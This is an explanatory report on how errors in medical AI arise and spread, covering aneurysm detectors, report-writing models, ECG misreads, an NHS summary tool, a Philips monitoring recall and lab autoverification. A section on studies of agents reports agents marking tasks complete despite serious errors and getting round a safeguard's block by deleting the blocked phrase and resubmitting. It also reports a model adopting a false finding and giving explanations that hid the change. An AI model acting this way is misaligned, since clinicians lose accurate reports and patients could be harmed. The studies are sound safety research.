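A program can receive a good image and still apply a cut-off that suits a different group of patients. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* reports that Northwell Health, a large American hospital network, ran Aidoc's program in shadow mode on 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries. The program looks for aneurysms, weak spots in an artery wall that bulge and can burst.

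Among inpatients, the program found 18 aneurysms that the radiologists' reports had left out and raised 7 false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only 4 such aneurysms, and false alarms outnumbered real findings. Matthew Barish of Northwell suggests that scans from wards and emergency units are more complex, which leaves more for the software to find. If aneurysms are also rarer among outpatients, each alarm is less likely to be right, for the same reason that most alarms were false in the example of the 10,000 chest X-rays.

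A similar problem arises when a pathologist cannot tell from a sample of thyroid cells whether a nodule is cancer. These "indeterminate" samples fall into two categories with different risks of cancer. Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that software needs a separate threshold for each category, because a single accuracy figure for both would hide how well it does on each.

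### Findings outside the list

Most detection programs look only for the abnormalities their makers chose to include. Bracco (2026) announced its aneurysm software in November, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it. The software identifies suspected saccular aneurysms (pouches on the side of an artery) wider than 3 mm. It isn't designed to identify smaller aneurysms or those of other shapes, so a scan without an alert may still contain one.

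A gap in a program's list can be much less obvious than that. On EU-TIRADS, the scale European doctors use to grade thyroid nodules, a nodule that looks markedly dark on ultrasound goes in category 5, the highest risk, while a mildly dark one usually goes in category 4. S-Detect does not distinguish between mildly and markedly dark, so it cannot separate the two categories. In the Copenhagen test, the cancer had a smooth border, a rounded shape and no specks of calcium. Its marked darkness was the only feature in the experts' description that put it in category 5, which may help explain why the program so often called it benign.

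Models that write reports can also rely on a fixed list of findings. According to supplementary material from Lim and colleagues, AIRead, the most accurate of the five models they tested, first classifies the image using 61 fixed categories of finding, then passes the results to a language model, which writes the text. This probably helps keep the text consistent with the image, but a disease outside the 61 categories is unlikely to appear in the report.

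A model that writes free text isn't limited to a fixed list of findings, but it may still be unable to detect some of the things it can describe. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports a test of six vision-language models on 247 chest X-rays that contained lung nodules. The best model found 27% of the nodules and the worst found under 1%. The test used the models without adapting them to the task, so better prompting might have raised their scores, and it did not compare them with dedicated nodule detectors. Louis Blankemeier, who runs the report-writing company Cognita, said it would be infeasible to check a model on each of the thousands of possible findings in advance (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*).

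### New equipment and new hospitals

Software trained on images from particular machines can be less accurate on images from a different machine, even when the patients are the same. Li and Wang describe a test in which Assaad and colleagues photographed the same 100 slides of thyroid cells with a laboratory scanner and with a smartphone. When comparing a cancerous slide with a benign one, the software scored the cancerous slide higher in 97.8% of pairs with the scanner images and 89.5% with the smartphone images. Varying the colours of the training images raised the smartphone result to 96.0%. The test covered only one change of equipment, and laboratories also prepare slides in different ways.

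Models can perform worse at a new hospital, where the machines, patients and reporting style differ from those they were trained on. Sharma and colleagues tested MAIRA-2, trained on public datasets from several institutions, on Mayo Clinic X-rays. It scored at least 10 points below MAIRA-X, which had learned from Mayo's own reports, on several measures, and they conclude that MAIRA-2 does not transfer well to Mayo. Part of the gap probably reflects wording, because some of the measures reward matching Mayo's reports. But MAIRA-2 was also worse at identifying tubes and catheters and describing their position, which matters more than style.

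### Errors in generated text

A written report can be wrong in many more ways than a classifier's score, which can only be too high or too low. *CRIMSON* (2026), a method for scoring generated reports, sorts errors into false findings, missing findings and wrong details about a real finding. It checks eight kinds of detail, including side, size, severity and change over time, and separates errors that could alter treatment from those that could not. For example, it treats calling a large abnormality "small" as significant and calling a small one "tiny" as negligible.

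These models sometimes invent information that the image could not have supplied, such as the patient's history or a comparison with an earlier scan. Lim and colleagues counted such statements as hallucinations in reports on single frontal chest X-rays. They found hallucinations in 0.3% of ratings of AIRead's reports, 5.4% for MedGemma, 11.0% for Lingshu, 12.3% for MedVersa and 17.4% for MAIRA-2, compared with 0.1% for radiologists' reports. MedVersa's report on a 26-year-old man with a collapsed lung included a statement about communication with a physician. A reader who believed it might assume that someone had already warned the treating doctor.

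Lim and colleagues did not count an invented disease as a hallucination if it could appear on an X-ray. MedVersa reported a pneumothorax in a 35-year-old man who had none, which would count as a hallucination under *CRIMSON* but only as a false finding under Lim and colleagues' definition. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of other combinations of models in which the rate ranged from 5.7% to 53.8%. An earlier model from Harrison.ai, which published the report, had the lowest rate.

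These inventions arise because the models' training rewards plausible text rather than verified fact, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* explains. The models also learn from real radiology reports, which are full of phrases such as "unchanged since the previous examination". In Lim and colleagues' test, Lingshu and MAIRA-2 both wrote comparisons with earlier scans, although they had received none. A false comparison may be more dangerous than an obvious invention, because it sounds routine. If a report describes a new nodule as unchanged, the doctor may decide that it needs no further tests.

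In the better models, omissions are more common than incorrect statements. Among the 600 Mayo cases, reviewers found a sentence that needed correcting in 12.3% of MAIRA-X's reports and 11.0% of the radiologists', but they found something missing in 12.7% and 8.0%, respectively. A radiologist checking a draft can question a wrong sentence but has no sentence to question when something has been left out. The gap was smaller in a large chest X-ray study included in Huang and colleagues' review of 101 studies, where reviewers found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of ratings of the model's reports and 17.8% of ratings of the radiologists'.

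Naming the wrong side of the body is a one-word mistake with serious consequences. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* notes that a report placing a pneumothorax in the right lung when it is in the left can lead to an intervention on the wrong side of the chest.

Smaller errors of position are harder to confirm because radiologists can disagree about them. One MAIRA-X draft placed the tip of a new catheter in the upper part of the large vein above the heart. Of the three radiologists who reviewed it, one put the tip in a different vein, another had the catheter looping into a vein in the neck, and the third accepted the draft. The model is weak on misplaced tubes, probably because only 8.4% of the tubes and catheters in Mayo's data were misplaced, which gave it few examples to learn from.

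Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong, a Stanford radiology professor who has evaluated more than ten report-writing models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. S-Detect, which does not write reports, mismeasured the width of thyroid nodules by an average of 2.4 mm, compared with 1.7 mm for the people using it. EU-TIRADS recommends a biopsy for category 5 nodules above 10 mm and category 4 nodules above 15 mm, so an error of that size can determine whether a patient has a biopsy.

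A report can contain any of these mistakes and still read clearly. Lim and colleagues' reviewers rated the language as clear in 88.0% of their assessments of Lingshu's reports and 78.1% of their assessments of the radiologists' reports. Yet Lingshu had more unacceptable misses than any of the other four models, and it failed to mention the 26-year-old's large pneumothorax.

### Comparing software with clinicians

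A fair comparison needs a standard that doesn't depend on either the software or the clinician. At Northwell, independent specialists in brain imaging decided the cases where the software and radiologists disagreed. By that standard, the software found 84.6% of the aneurysms and the radiologists 71.8%. The software found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists' reports had left out, many of them among the smallest, but it missed 30 that the radiologists had found and raised 46 false alarms. The radiologists' positive findings were correct 92.7% of the time, against 78.2% for the software.

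The percentages imply 195 known aneurysms:

| | In the radiologist's report | Not in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 110 | 55 |
| Not flagged | 30 | Unknown |

The specialists reviewed only disagreements, so nobody counted the aneurysms that both the software and the radiologists missed. The radiologists missed a third of the aneurysms that the software flagged (55 of 165). If they also missed a third of those it did not flag, the 30 of these that they found would be two thirds of 45, and both would have missed the other 15. The software's sensitivity would then be about 79% and the radiologists' 67%. The real figures are probably lower still, since an aneurysm that is hard for one to detect is likely to be hard for the other. The software still found more aneurysms than the radiologists, but the published figures overstate the sensitivity of both.

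Clinicians also leave some of what they see out of their reports. In Lim and colleagues' study, same-day CT scans showed an enlarged heart in 75 patients. The radiologists' X-ray reports mentioned it for 16 of them, and AIRead's reports for 65. But the radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, so the radiologists may have noticed many of the enlarged hearts and thought them not worth mentioning in a patient with fever or breathlessness. They were also working during a national doctors' strike, which Lim and colleagues say may have lowered their performance. AIRead wrongly reported an enlarged heart in 89 of the 403 patients without one, compared with 7 for the radiologists.

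Error counts are also uncertain because reviewers disagree. In the Mayo study, more than 80% of the sentence errors and omissions were flagged by only one of the three radiologists who read each report. Three senior radiologists then rechecked every critical error and decided by majority. This lowered the critical error rate from 3.0% to 1.2% for the original reports and from about 4.7% to 3.1% for the model's. The model's rate was therefore about 1.5 times the radiologists' before the recheck and about 2.5 times after it.

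Researchers can use patient survival to judge heart measurements without relying on anyone's opinion of an image. A London team did this to compare software with clinicians at measuring the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors use this measurement to decide on drugs, surgery and implanted devices. The study covered 27,382 patients who had heart MRI scans in London or Pittsburgh, of whom 3,458 died over a median of 5.6 years, according to International Business Times' *AI Analyzes Cardiac MRI Scans in 3 Seconds*. The software took 2 to 3 seconds per patient, compared with about 13 minutes for expert analysis, and nobody corrected its output.

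Software that measures heart function from MRI scans made errors in about 1% of patients, affecting 0.08% of images, according to HealthDay's *AI Better Assesses Heart Function From MRI Than Clinicians* (2026). Its values predicted death slightly better than those in the clinicians' original reports. The difference was 0.033 on the C index, which measures how often a test correctly ranks which of two patients will die sooner, or about three more correct rankings in every 100 pairs. After adjustment for age and sex, the difference was 0.004, or four in 1,000. The clinicians' values came from routine reports by many people rather than a careful rereading, and the senior researcher, Rhodri Davies, invented the tool.

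The software also gave lower ejection fractions on average than the clinicians, which the researchers attribute partly to more consistent handling of small muscles inside the chamber. A uniform shift does not affect the C index, which depends only on how patients are ranked. Taking three points off every patient's value, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged. But doctors use fixed cut-offs to decide treatment, so if a hospital switched to the software without adjusting them, some patients could fall below a cut-off even though their hearts had not changed.

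### The Cognita study

In November 2026 Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced the results of a much larger comparison, which tested vision-language models that its own subsidiary, Cognita, develops to draft reports on X-rays and CT scans. Mosaic belongs to Radiology Partners, an American company whose network includes more than 4,000 radiologists. Mosaic's researchers ran the models on 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already reported without AI, and compared the drafts with the original reports for 50 significant conditions. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a large random subset of the cases with a finding in the draft, the report or both, without knowing which it came from.

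Mosaic counted the findings that only the model had reported and the panel confirmed, and calls the result the enhanced detection rate. This appears to be a share of what the radiologists had reported, since one figure exceeds 100%:

| Examinations | Number | Conditions | Average extra findings | Range | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans | 71,707 | 35 | 40.9% | 5.2% to 109.6% | Fractures on head CT 73.4%, pancreatic masses 50.4% |
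| Chest X-rays | 100,000 | 10 | 43.4% | 12.7% to 57.5% | Lung nodules or masses 57.5%, pneumothorax 46.5% |
| Bone, joint and abdominal X-rays | 66,198 | 5 | 23.9% | 6.8% to 45.8% | Suspicious bone lesions 45.8%, bone infections 27.1% |

The reviewers judged 91.2% of the chest X-ray drafts error-free, compared with 83.0% of the radiologists' reports. For bone, joint and abdominal X-rays, 3.7% of the drafts contained a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the radiologists' reports. For CT, Mosaic reports only that the drafts' error rates were comparable or lower.

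Mosaic also measured the efficiency of radiologists who used the drafts under a research protocol, because the FDA has not yet authorised the models for sale. Among those who had read at least 50 examinations with drafted reports, efficiency rose on average by more than 27% on CT and by 31% on X-rays over their own earlier performance. If efficiency means examinations read per hour, the time per examination fell by about 21% on CT and 24% on X-rays. By 22 October 2026 the models had drafted reports for about 6.3 million X-rays and 1.7 million CT scans, and were drafting more than 37,000 a day.

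The numbers are impressive, and blinding the panels was a strength. But the headline measure covers only what the models added. At Northwell the software also added 39% to the radiologists' findings, while missing 30 aneurysms they had reported. Mosaic's announcement gives no comparable count of its models' missed findings, or of their false alarms for each condition. The panels also did not review cases in which neither the draft nor the report contained a finding.

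The radiologists may have seen some of the extra findings and chosen not to report them. A radiologist checking a head CT for bleeding might notice an old broken nose but leave it out of the report, and a study based on written reports would count that fracture as missed. This would matter less for a pancreatic mass, which few radiologists would knowingly omit.

A retrospective study also cannot show whether an extra finding would have changed anything for the patient. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster, but this jury is out* (2026) describes a review by radiologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, of breast cancers diagnosed between two screening mammograms. In retrospective studies, software flagged signs of 5% to 78% of these cancers on the earlier mammogram. Hannah Milch, one of the reviewers, said that this is very different from proving that the software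 would have led to an earlier diagnosis. For that, a radiologist would have had to notice the flag among the false ones and agree to call the woman back.

The efficiency figures share the weakness of any before-and-after comparison. They also leave out radiologists who used the drafts fewer than 50 times, perhaps because the drafts did not help them. In March, AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* had reported a company figure of 18% for chest X-rays. The models may have improved since then, or the later group may have included more enthusiasts.

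### Why the kind of error matters

When software works beside a clinician, its average accuracy matters less than how much its mistakes overlap with the clinician's. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 tumours. A program with 80% sensitivity adds nothing if it finds the same 80. If its 80 include the 20 that the radiologist missed, the total would rise to 100, provided the radiologist accepted every correct flag.

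*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* compared two human readers with three programs that detect bleeding inside the skull, on about 3,900 emergency scans, 176 of which showed a bleed. The readers found 86.4% and 95.5% of the bleeds. The weakest program found only 61.4%, but still caught 6 of the 24 bleeds that one reader missed and 3 of the 8 that the other missed. If its misses had been unrelated to theirs, it would have caught about 15 and 5, so some bleeds were hard for both the program and the readers.

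The program also raised 105 false alarms. The study's combined results count only the readers' own false alarms, which assumes that a reader would reject all of the program's. This may be reasonable for obvious mistakes. The best program's false alarms often came from clear image artifacts or normal anatomy, which a radiologist can dismiss quickly. Others would take longer to rule out, and how often a program is wrong doesn't show how clinicians respond to its errors.

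Software can also miss things that are obvious to people. Few radiologists would overlook a large pneumothorax like the one Lingshu left out. The aneurysms that the software added at Northwell, by contrast, were often tiny. A single error rate counts both equally, although a large pneumothorax may need treatment within minutes and a small aneurysm may never burst.

Clinicians' errors also vary from person to person and from day to day. Their ejection fraction measurements differed with technique and a preference for certain round numbers, so a second clinician would often have corrected the first. A program tends to repeat its errors on the same kind of image. A blind spot in Cognita's models could affect any of 37,000 examinations a day, rather than only the scans one radiologist reads, and running the same model again would be unlikely to reveal it.

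## How does one wrong result spread through a patient's care?

A wrong interpretation does no harm until someone acts on it, and that person is often not the one who could have checked it. A machine may misidentify a heart rhythm at a family doctor's practice, the doctor may sign the report between appointments, and a year later a hospital doctor may prescribe a drug based on it. Looking at the original tracing would reveal the mistake at any of these points, but people become less likely to do so over time.

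Researchers have most closely studied how a wrong result affects later care in the case of atrial fibrillation, an abnormal heart rhythm. Patients with atrial fibrillation often take anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting to prevent strokes. These drugs can cause serious bleeding, so a patient who takes them because of a wrong diagnosis runs that risk without the benefit.

### From the printout to the prescription

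The error is easiest to question on the printout, where the reader can compare the words "atrial fibrillation" with the tracing. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) collected ECGs from 31 primary care centres in southern Sweden over the first half of 2016. The software had diagnosed 988 patients with atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm that calls for the same anticoagulants. Experts reread the tracings and found the label wrong in 89 patients (9%). About half of the false labels came from extra beats, which make the pulse irregular although the P waves are still there.

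Then a doctor reviews the printout. Lindow and colleagues found the doctor's own interpretation in the notes of 77 of the 89 patients, and in 36 of those cases (47%) the doctor had not corrected the false label. The label then has a doctor's authority behind it, and a later reader cannot tell whether that doctor studied the tracing or just accepted the printed words. Whether a false label gets corrected also depends on who reviews it. Chiu and colleagues found that physicians with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the software's ECG reports, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years and 28.4% for the most senior group, so experience alone doesn't explain the difference.

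Next the diagnosis enters the patient's record, and often the problem list, a running summary of conditions that other clinicians tend to read first. An entry there usually gives the name of the condition without the tracing that led to it. A doctor who doubts the diagnosis has to find the original ECG and feel sure enough to overrule a colleague. A false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation is even harder to correct, because the condition can come and go. If next month's ECG is normal, the doctor may reasonably conclude that the patient was between episodes.

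Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, found 43 patients who received a final diagnosis of atrial fibrillation because of a misread ECG. Lindow and colleagues warn that a diagnosis tends to "stick" and affect later care.

In Sweden, the false labels led doctors to start anticoagulants in 12 patients, send 10 patients to an emergency department and refer one for cardioversion, a procedure to reset the heart's rhythm. Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding in the records of the 12 patients on anticoagulants, but the group is too small for this to be reassuring. They cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds a year for every 100 people on these drugs, which would mean one major bleed every two or three years among 12 people.

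Once a patient takes the drug, the prescription seems to confirm the diagnosis, since a new doctor will assume that a colleague had a good reason for it. Doctors are also less comfortable stopping the drug than continuing it, because stopping it may cause a stroke if the diagnosis was right. Five of the 12 Swedish patients were later diagnosed correctly, at follow-up or by the regional service that supervises anticoagulants. Lindow and colleagues suggest that this service should have skilled readers recheck the ECG of every patient referred to it. That seems sensible, as all nine doctors in the study who asked a cardiologist for a second opinion received the right answer.

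Two hospital studies found different rates at each step. For *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs that software had interpreted. Lindow and colleagues summarise the results.

| Study | Setting | False labels | False labels that doctors let stand | Patients wrongly treated |
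|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 382 of 1,085 patients (35%) | 92 of 382 (24%) | 39 |
| Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 9% | 15% | – |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 89 of 988 patients (9%) | 36 of 77 (47%) | 12, counting anticoagulants only |

The Swedish doctors failed to correct twice the share of false labels that Bogun's doctors did, but they wrongly treated only 1.2% of all the patients the software had labelled, compared with 3.6% in the earlier study, because better software more than made up for their weaker checking. Both studies included only ECGs that the software had labelled with one of these rhythms, so neither could follow patients whose atrial fibrillation it had missed.

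In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), Avidan, Weizman and colleagues asked 196 primary care physicians in Israel to interpret 40 Apple Watch tracings, each shown with the watch's own label. The label was wrong on half of them. The physicians recognised 74.2% of the atrial fibrillation tracings and 75.2% of the normal ones. A wrong label multiplied the odds of misreading atrial fibrillation by 32.3. Given the physicians' average accuracy, this implies that they missed about 3% of atrial fibrillation tracings when the label was right and about half when it was wrong.

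Some of that gap must reflect the tracings, since one that misleads a watch is probably harder for a person to read too. No physician saw the same tracings without labels. Real watches are also wrong much less than half the time. Even so, a patient who arrives saying "my watch shows atrial fibrillation" has already started the process that the ECG printout starts in a clinic.

### When software writes the record itself

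Software can also put a false diagnosis straight into the record. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a London man was invited to a diabetic screening appointment although he did not have diabetes. Annie, a tool from Anima Health, had summarised his hospital visit for severe tonsillitis and invented diabetes, suspected heart disease and a hospital address. According to an extract from Patient Safety Learning, a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the next day, and the two of them found the entry.

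A person was supposed to check Annie's summaries. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?* quotes the health service's explanation that a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft, was distracted, and "inadvertently saved the original version rather than the updated version". The error began in a summary, not a test, but a wrong test result could take the same route from draft to record to appointment letter.

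Nobody knows how often a wrong result spreads through a patient's care. ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety or risk. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output.

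Hospitals are now considering agents, which are language models that can use software tools and act in connected systems. An agent might record that someone has phoned a result through to the ward, or mark a follow-up scan as done. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six agents at the Charité hospital in Berlin in October, using a simulated records system with invented patients. The agents had to record findings and who knew about them, prepare notes for meetings of cancer specialists, and update the status of follow-up recommendations.

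The researchers wrote 48 cases and made a second version of 43 of them by adding a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 runs. A program that used no language model then compared every structured entry with answers that three radiologists had agreed on. Errors that could have immediate consequences for the patient counted as high-severity.

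| Protection | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Plus fixed rules, such as a check that the cited report is current | 16.7% |
| Plus a second language model that reviewed each entry | 13.2% |

The two safeguards together removed about a third of the errors. The improvement from the rules alone was small enough to be due to chance. The choice of agent mattered more, since the error rate with basic permissions ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

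Misleading statements raised the error rate from 14.9% to 25.0% under basic permissions. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, whether or not an error followed, and cited it as the source for 58% of the false statements they wrote in these cases. A doctor who followed the citation would find a real letter that gave the wrong side. Fixed rules can confirm that a document exists and belongs to the right patient, but they can't detect whether its contents are clinically wrong.

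In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, and no one had told the treating doctor. A report on the previous day's chest X-ray mentioned a phone call about fluid around the lung. One agent correctly recorded that no one had communicated the embolism, but it also listed the fluid as "communicated in person" in the notes for the CT. A reader could have thought the ward already knew about the CT findings. The rules blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination. If the entry had gone through, the patient's urgent treatment might have been delayed because everyone assumed that someone else had called.

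More than half of the high-severity errors (55%) arose when the agent reported a task complete. These may be the hardest to notice, because people no longer check a task once it is complete. In 41 of the 170 runs in which the safeguards rightly blocked something, a high-severity error remained, for example because the agent deleted the blocked phrase and resubmitted the rest. About two thirds of all blocks under the fullest protection stopped correct entries. In a real hospital, each of these would require another attempt or take up a person's time.

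The cases were synthetic, text-only and in German, and the researchers chose many of them to be difficult, so 13.2% is not an estimate of what would happen on a ward. How the errors arose is more informative than the rate.

Software may also be more likely to repeat an error when it is attributed to a doctor. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models from Anthropic answered 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, first from the image alone and then after being given a false finding. The most advanced model abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from an image-analysis tool, and in 10 of 13 when it came in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

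The model's explanations hid the change. In one case, it first described the diaphragm as normally domed, but after being given the false sentence, it described the dome as lost and cited the image as evidence. Anyone reading only the final answer would see what looked like an independent second opinion. The pilot was small, and the radiologist's sentence also differed from the tool's output in format and delivery, so the radiologist's name may not be what caused the difference. If the effect is real, a hospital that runs one program on another's reports cannot count their agreement as confirmation.

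### One fault, many patients

In October, Cognita's models were producing 37,000 draft reports a day. At that volume, a fault in 1 report out of 1,000 would produce 37 wrong drafts a day, or about 13,500 a year, all wrong in the same way. If 1,000 radiologists shared the drafts equally, each would see the fault about once every 27 days. Most would correct it or miss it without any reason to suspect a pattern, though the pattern would be obvious to someone who saw a day's 37 wrong drafts together.

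Errors that radiologists miss could also remain after the model that made them is replaced. If the archives used to train new models include uncorrected drafts, a new model could learn the old one's mistakes from reports that radiologists signed.

Particle.news' *NHS Orders 55,000 Diabetes Retests After Faulty Lab Machines Trigger False Results* reports that Trinity Biotech analysers at 16 English hospital trusts gave HbA1c readings that were slightly too high. People with borderline results could therefore be wrongly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Health service leaders described the clinical risk as low. The fault was in measurement, not interpretation, but here too a second test on the same machine would tend to confirm the first. The regulator received the first reports of a problem in April 2024 and issued its advice in July 2025.

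### Results that never arrive

Failing to pass on a correct result can also harm a patient. Philips runs a service in the United States for patients who wear a heart monitor at home. The monitor sends stretches of ECG to an application that sorts them, a cardiology technician reviews the important ones, and the service reports them to the doctor who ordered the monitoring. From July 2022 to July 2024, the application failed to send some of the important stretches to a technician.

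According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), the events were lost because a step called "Secondary Analysis" was disabled. They included episodes the software had identified as atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat, ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm from the main pumping chambers) and severe heart block. Some met the criteria for alerting the doctor. The software had therefore done its part of the interpretation, but the step that should have brought in a person failed.

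The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* puts the recall in the agency's most serious class and lists 109 reported injuries and 2 reported deaths related to the problem. These reports do not prove that the missing alerts caused the harm. The recall record gives a quantity of about 130,000 among 41,282 customers but does not name the unit. Philips (2025) calls the fault a "software configuration issue", refers to a limited number of prescriptions and says it found the problem through its own surveillance.

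In this case, the doctors had a report that looked just like that of a patient whose heart had behaved normally, so neither they nor the patient had a reason to ask for more, and the fault lasted two years. A false diagnosis would have left an entry that somebody could question.

To correct the error, Philips wrote to its customers on 18 December 2024, five months after the affected period ended. Doctors had to log in to a website, review a list of their patients and choose whose recordings Philips should process again. Any urgent event found this way would appear in a new summary report and would not trigger the usual alert. Philips left it to the doctors to tell patients. A patient whose arrhythmia was recorded in July 2022 could therefore learn of it about 29 months later at the earliest, and only if the doctor completed every step.

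### Patients who read the result first

In the United States, a wrong result may reach the patient before the doctor has seen it. The federal 21st Century Cures Act bars health systems from unreasonably delaying patients' access to their electronic records, and hospitals generally post reports online as soon as they are final. *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Hardner, 2026) cites a 2024 study at one large health system in which patients opened 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who had ordered the scan did. Those patients form a first impression of the finding before their doctor can tell them whether it fits their symptoms.

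Many people then turn to a chatbot. Hardner cites OpenAI's figure that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, though this covers all health questions, not only those about test results. Morris Panner, president of the imaging software company Intelerad, gave a chatbot the results of a personal scan, partly to avoid bothering a busy physician. It replied that Panner looked fine in general, with a question or two for a doctor.

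Asking a chatbot to explain a scan report is reasonable if both the report and the explanation are right. But a chatbot that receives only the text cannot check whether the radiologist or the drafting software missed something on the scan. Eminovic and colleagues cite research in which language models adopted invented details from clinical notes, and other work in which models often presented uncertain findings as definite when summarising clinical text. A chatbot could turn a radiologist's "possible nodule" into a definite one, or repeat in clear, friendly prose a report's mistake about which side of the body is affected.

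Uploading the image instead of the report does not solve the problem. In the ECG test, ChatGPT-5 would have told all nine people with first-degree AV block that they did not have it.

The evidence on accuracy contains more examples than rates. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) reports that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens when patients ask about test results.

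A more hopeful study, also cited by Hardner, surveyed people about summaries of lung cancer screening reports that a language model had rewritten for patients. Respondents said they understood more and felt less anxious. The study measured self-reported understanding of hypothetical cases, so it cannot show whether real patients would book the right follow-up. Lower anxiety helps a patient whose scan is clear, but a patient with a missed or understated finding may need some anxiety to prompt a call to their doctor.

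Corrections also spread less widely than the original report. A hospital can amend a report in its own system, but that doesn't correct an explanation the patient has already read, saved or forwarded to relatives.

Early access can help patients catch some errors before anyone acts on them, because they know which knee hurts, whether they have had an operation, and whether anyone phoned them about a result. The London man knew he did not have diabetes, but he could not have told whether software had measured his ejection fraction correctly or overlooked a small aneurysm.

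## How are errors found before and after a report goes out?

Laboratories and hospitals have to find the errors that patients cannot. They run some checks before a result goes out and others months later. Software can check a blood result by comparing it with other numbers, but an imaging report is prose, which is much harder to check.

### Rules that hold back a blood result

Autoverification releases a result without human review only if it passes every rule. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the rules at a 535-bed university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month.

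The laboratory regularly measures control samples with known values, and the software's rules stop it from releasing results for a test when the control measurements stray too far from those values. The analyser also flags clots, material carried over from the previous sample, and substances in the serum that would distort a measurement.

Under other rules, the software accepts most tests' results if they fall inside the reference interval, widened at each end by the measurement error that the laboratory tolerates. For glucose and cholesterol, it widens the clinical decision limits instead. A specialist always reviews critical values, which may need urgent action.

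Consistency rules compare results from the same patient and can catch badly handled samples whose results could otherwise be mistaken for an emergency. Direct bilirubin is one part of total bilirubin, so it cannot exceed the total. A potassium above 7 mmol/L together with low calcium suggests that EDTA, a tube additive that usually contains potassium and binds calcium, has contaminated the sample. Very low glucose with high potassium suggests that the tube stood too long, because blood cells keep using glucose and leaking potassium.

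The delta check compares a result with the patient's previous one, which in Çanakkale can be up to 90 days old. A large change means either that the patient's condition has changed or that something is wrong with the sample, as the Croatian recommendations in *Post-analytical laboratory work* point out. The blood may even have come from someone else. To set the limit, the laboratory needs to know how far two results from a stable patient can differ by chance:

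smallest meaningful change = √2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the analyser's variation and CV_I is the patient's normal variation, both as percentages of the average result. The formula includes √2 because the old and new results both vary. Z is 1.96 if a stable patient may trigger the rule by chance 5% of the time, or 2.58 if 1% of the time. If the analyser varies by 3% and the patient by 5%, the combined variation is √34, or 5.8%, and the smallest meaningful change is 1.41 × 1.96 × 5.8%, or about 16%. The software holds any result that has changed by more than that. Çanakkale's limits range from 5% for sodium, which the body controls tightly, to 102.5% for direct bilirubin.

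Many hospital patients are not stable, though. In *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (2026), Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues calculated a limit of 19% for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, at a hospital in Ankara. They used the stricter Z, so about 1% of stable patients should have exceeded the limit. In a week when frequent control samples showed no analyser fault, 17% of patients did. A specialist who reviews held results will therefore mostly see real changes, which makes it easier to miss the occasional mix-up.

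In Çanakkale, the software released 71% of results, but it released every result for only 21% of tubes. One tube usually supplies several tests. If each test had a 71% chance of passing, independently of the others, all five results from a five-test tube would pass 18% of the time. Once the software has held a result, any repeat of that test also goes to a specialist, so the laboratory cannot clear a suspicious result by rerunning the test until it passes.

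### Analysers that drift

A delta check is poor at detecting a slow fault. If an analyser reads 1% higher each week, the results of a patient tested monthly rise by about 4% each time, far below the 16% limit. After ten weeks everyone's results are about 10% too high, which is still below the limit even for a patient last tested before the drift began. New patients have no earlier result to compare.

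Control samples can miss slow errors. *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data* notes that errors from ageing reagents or worn parts can stay below the detection threshold for long periods. A common rule stops the analyser when a control result is more than three standard deviations from its target. If the analyser reads one standard deviation too high, a single control breaks that rule only about 1 time in 44. Laboratories add rules for repeated smaller deviations, but they still run controls only at intervals.

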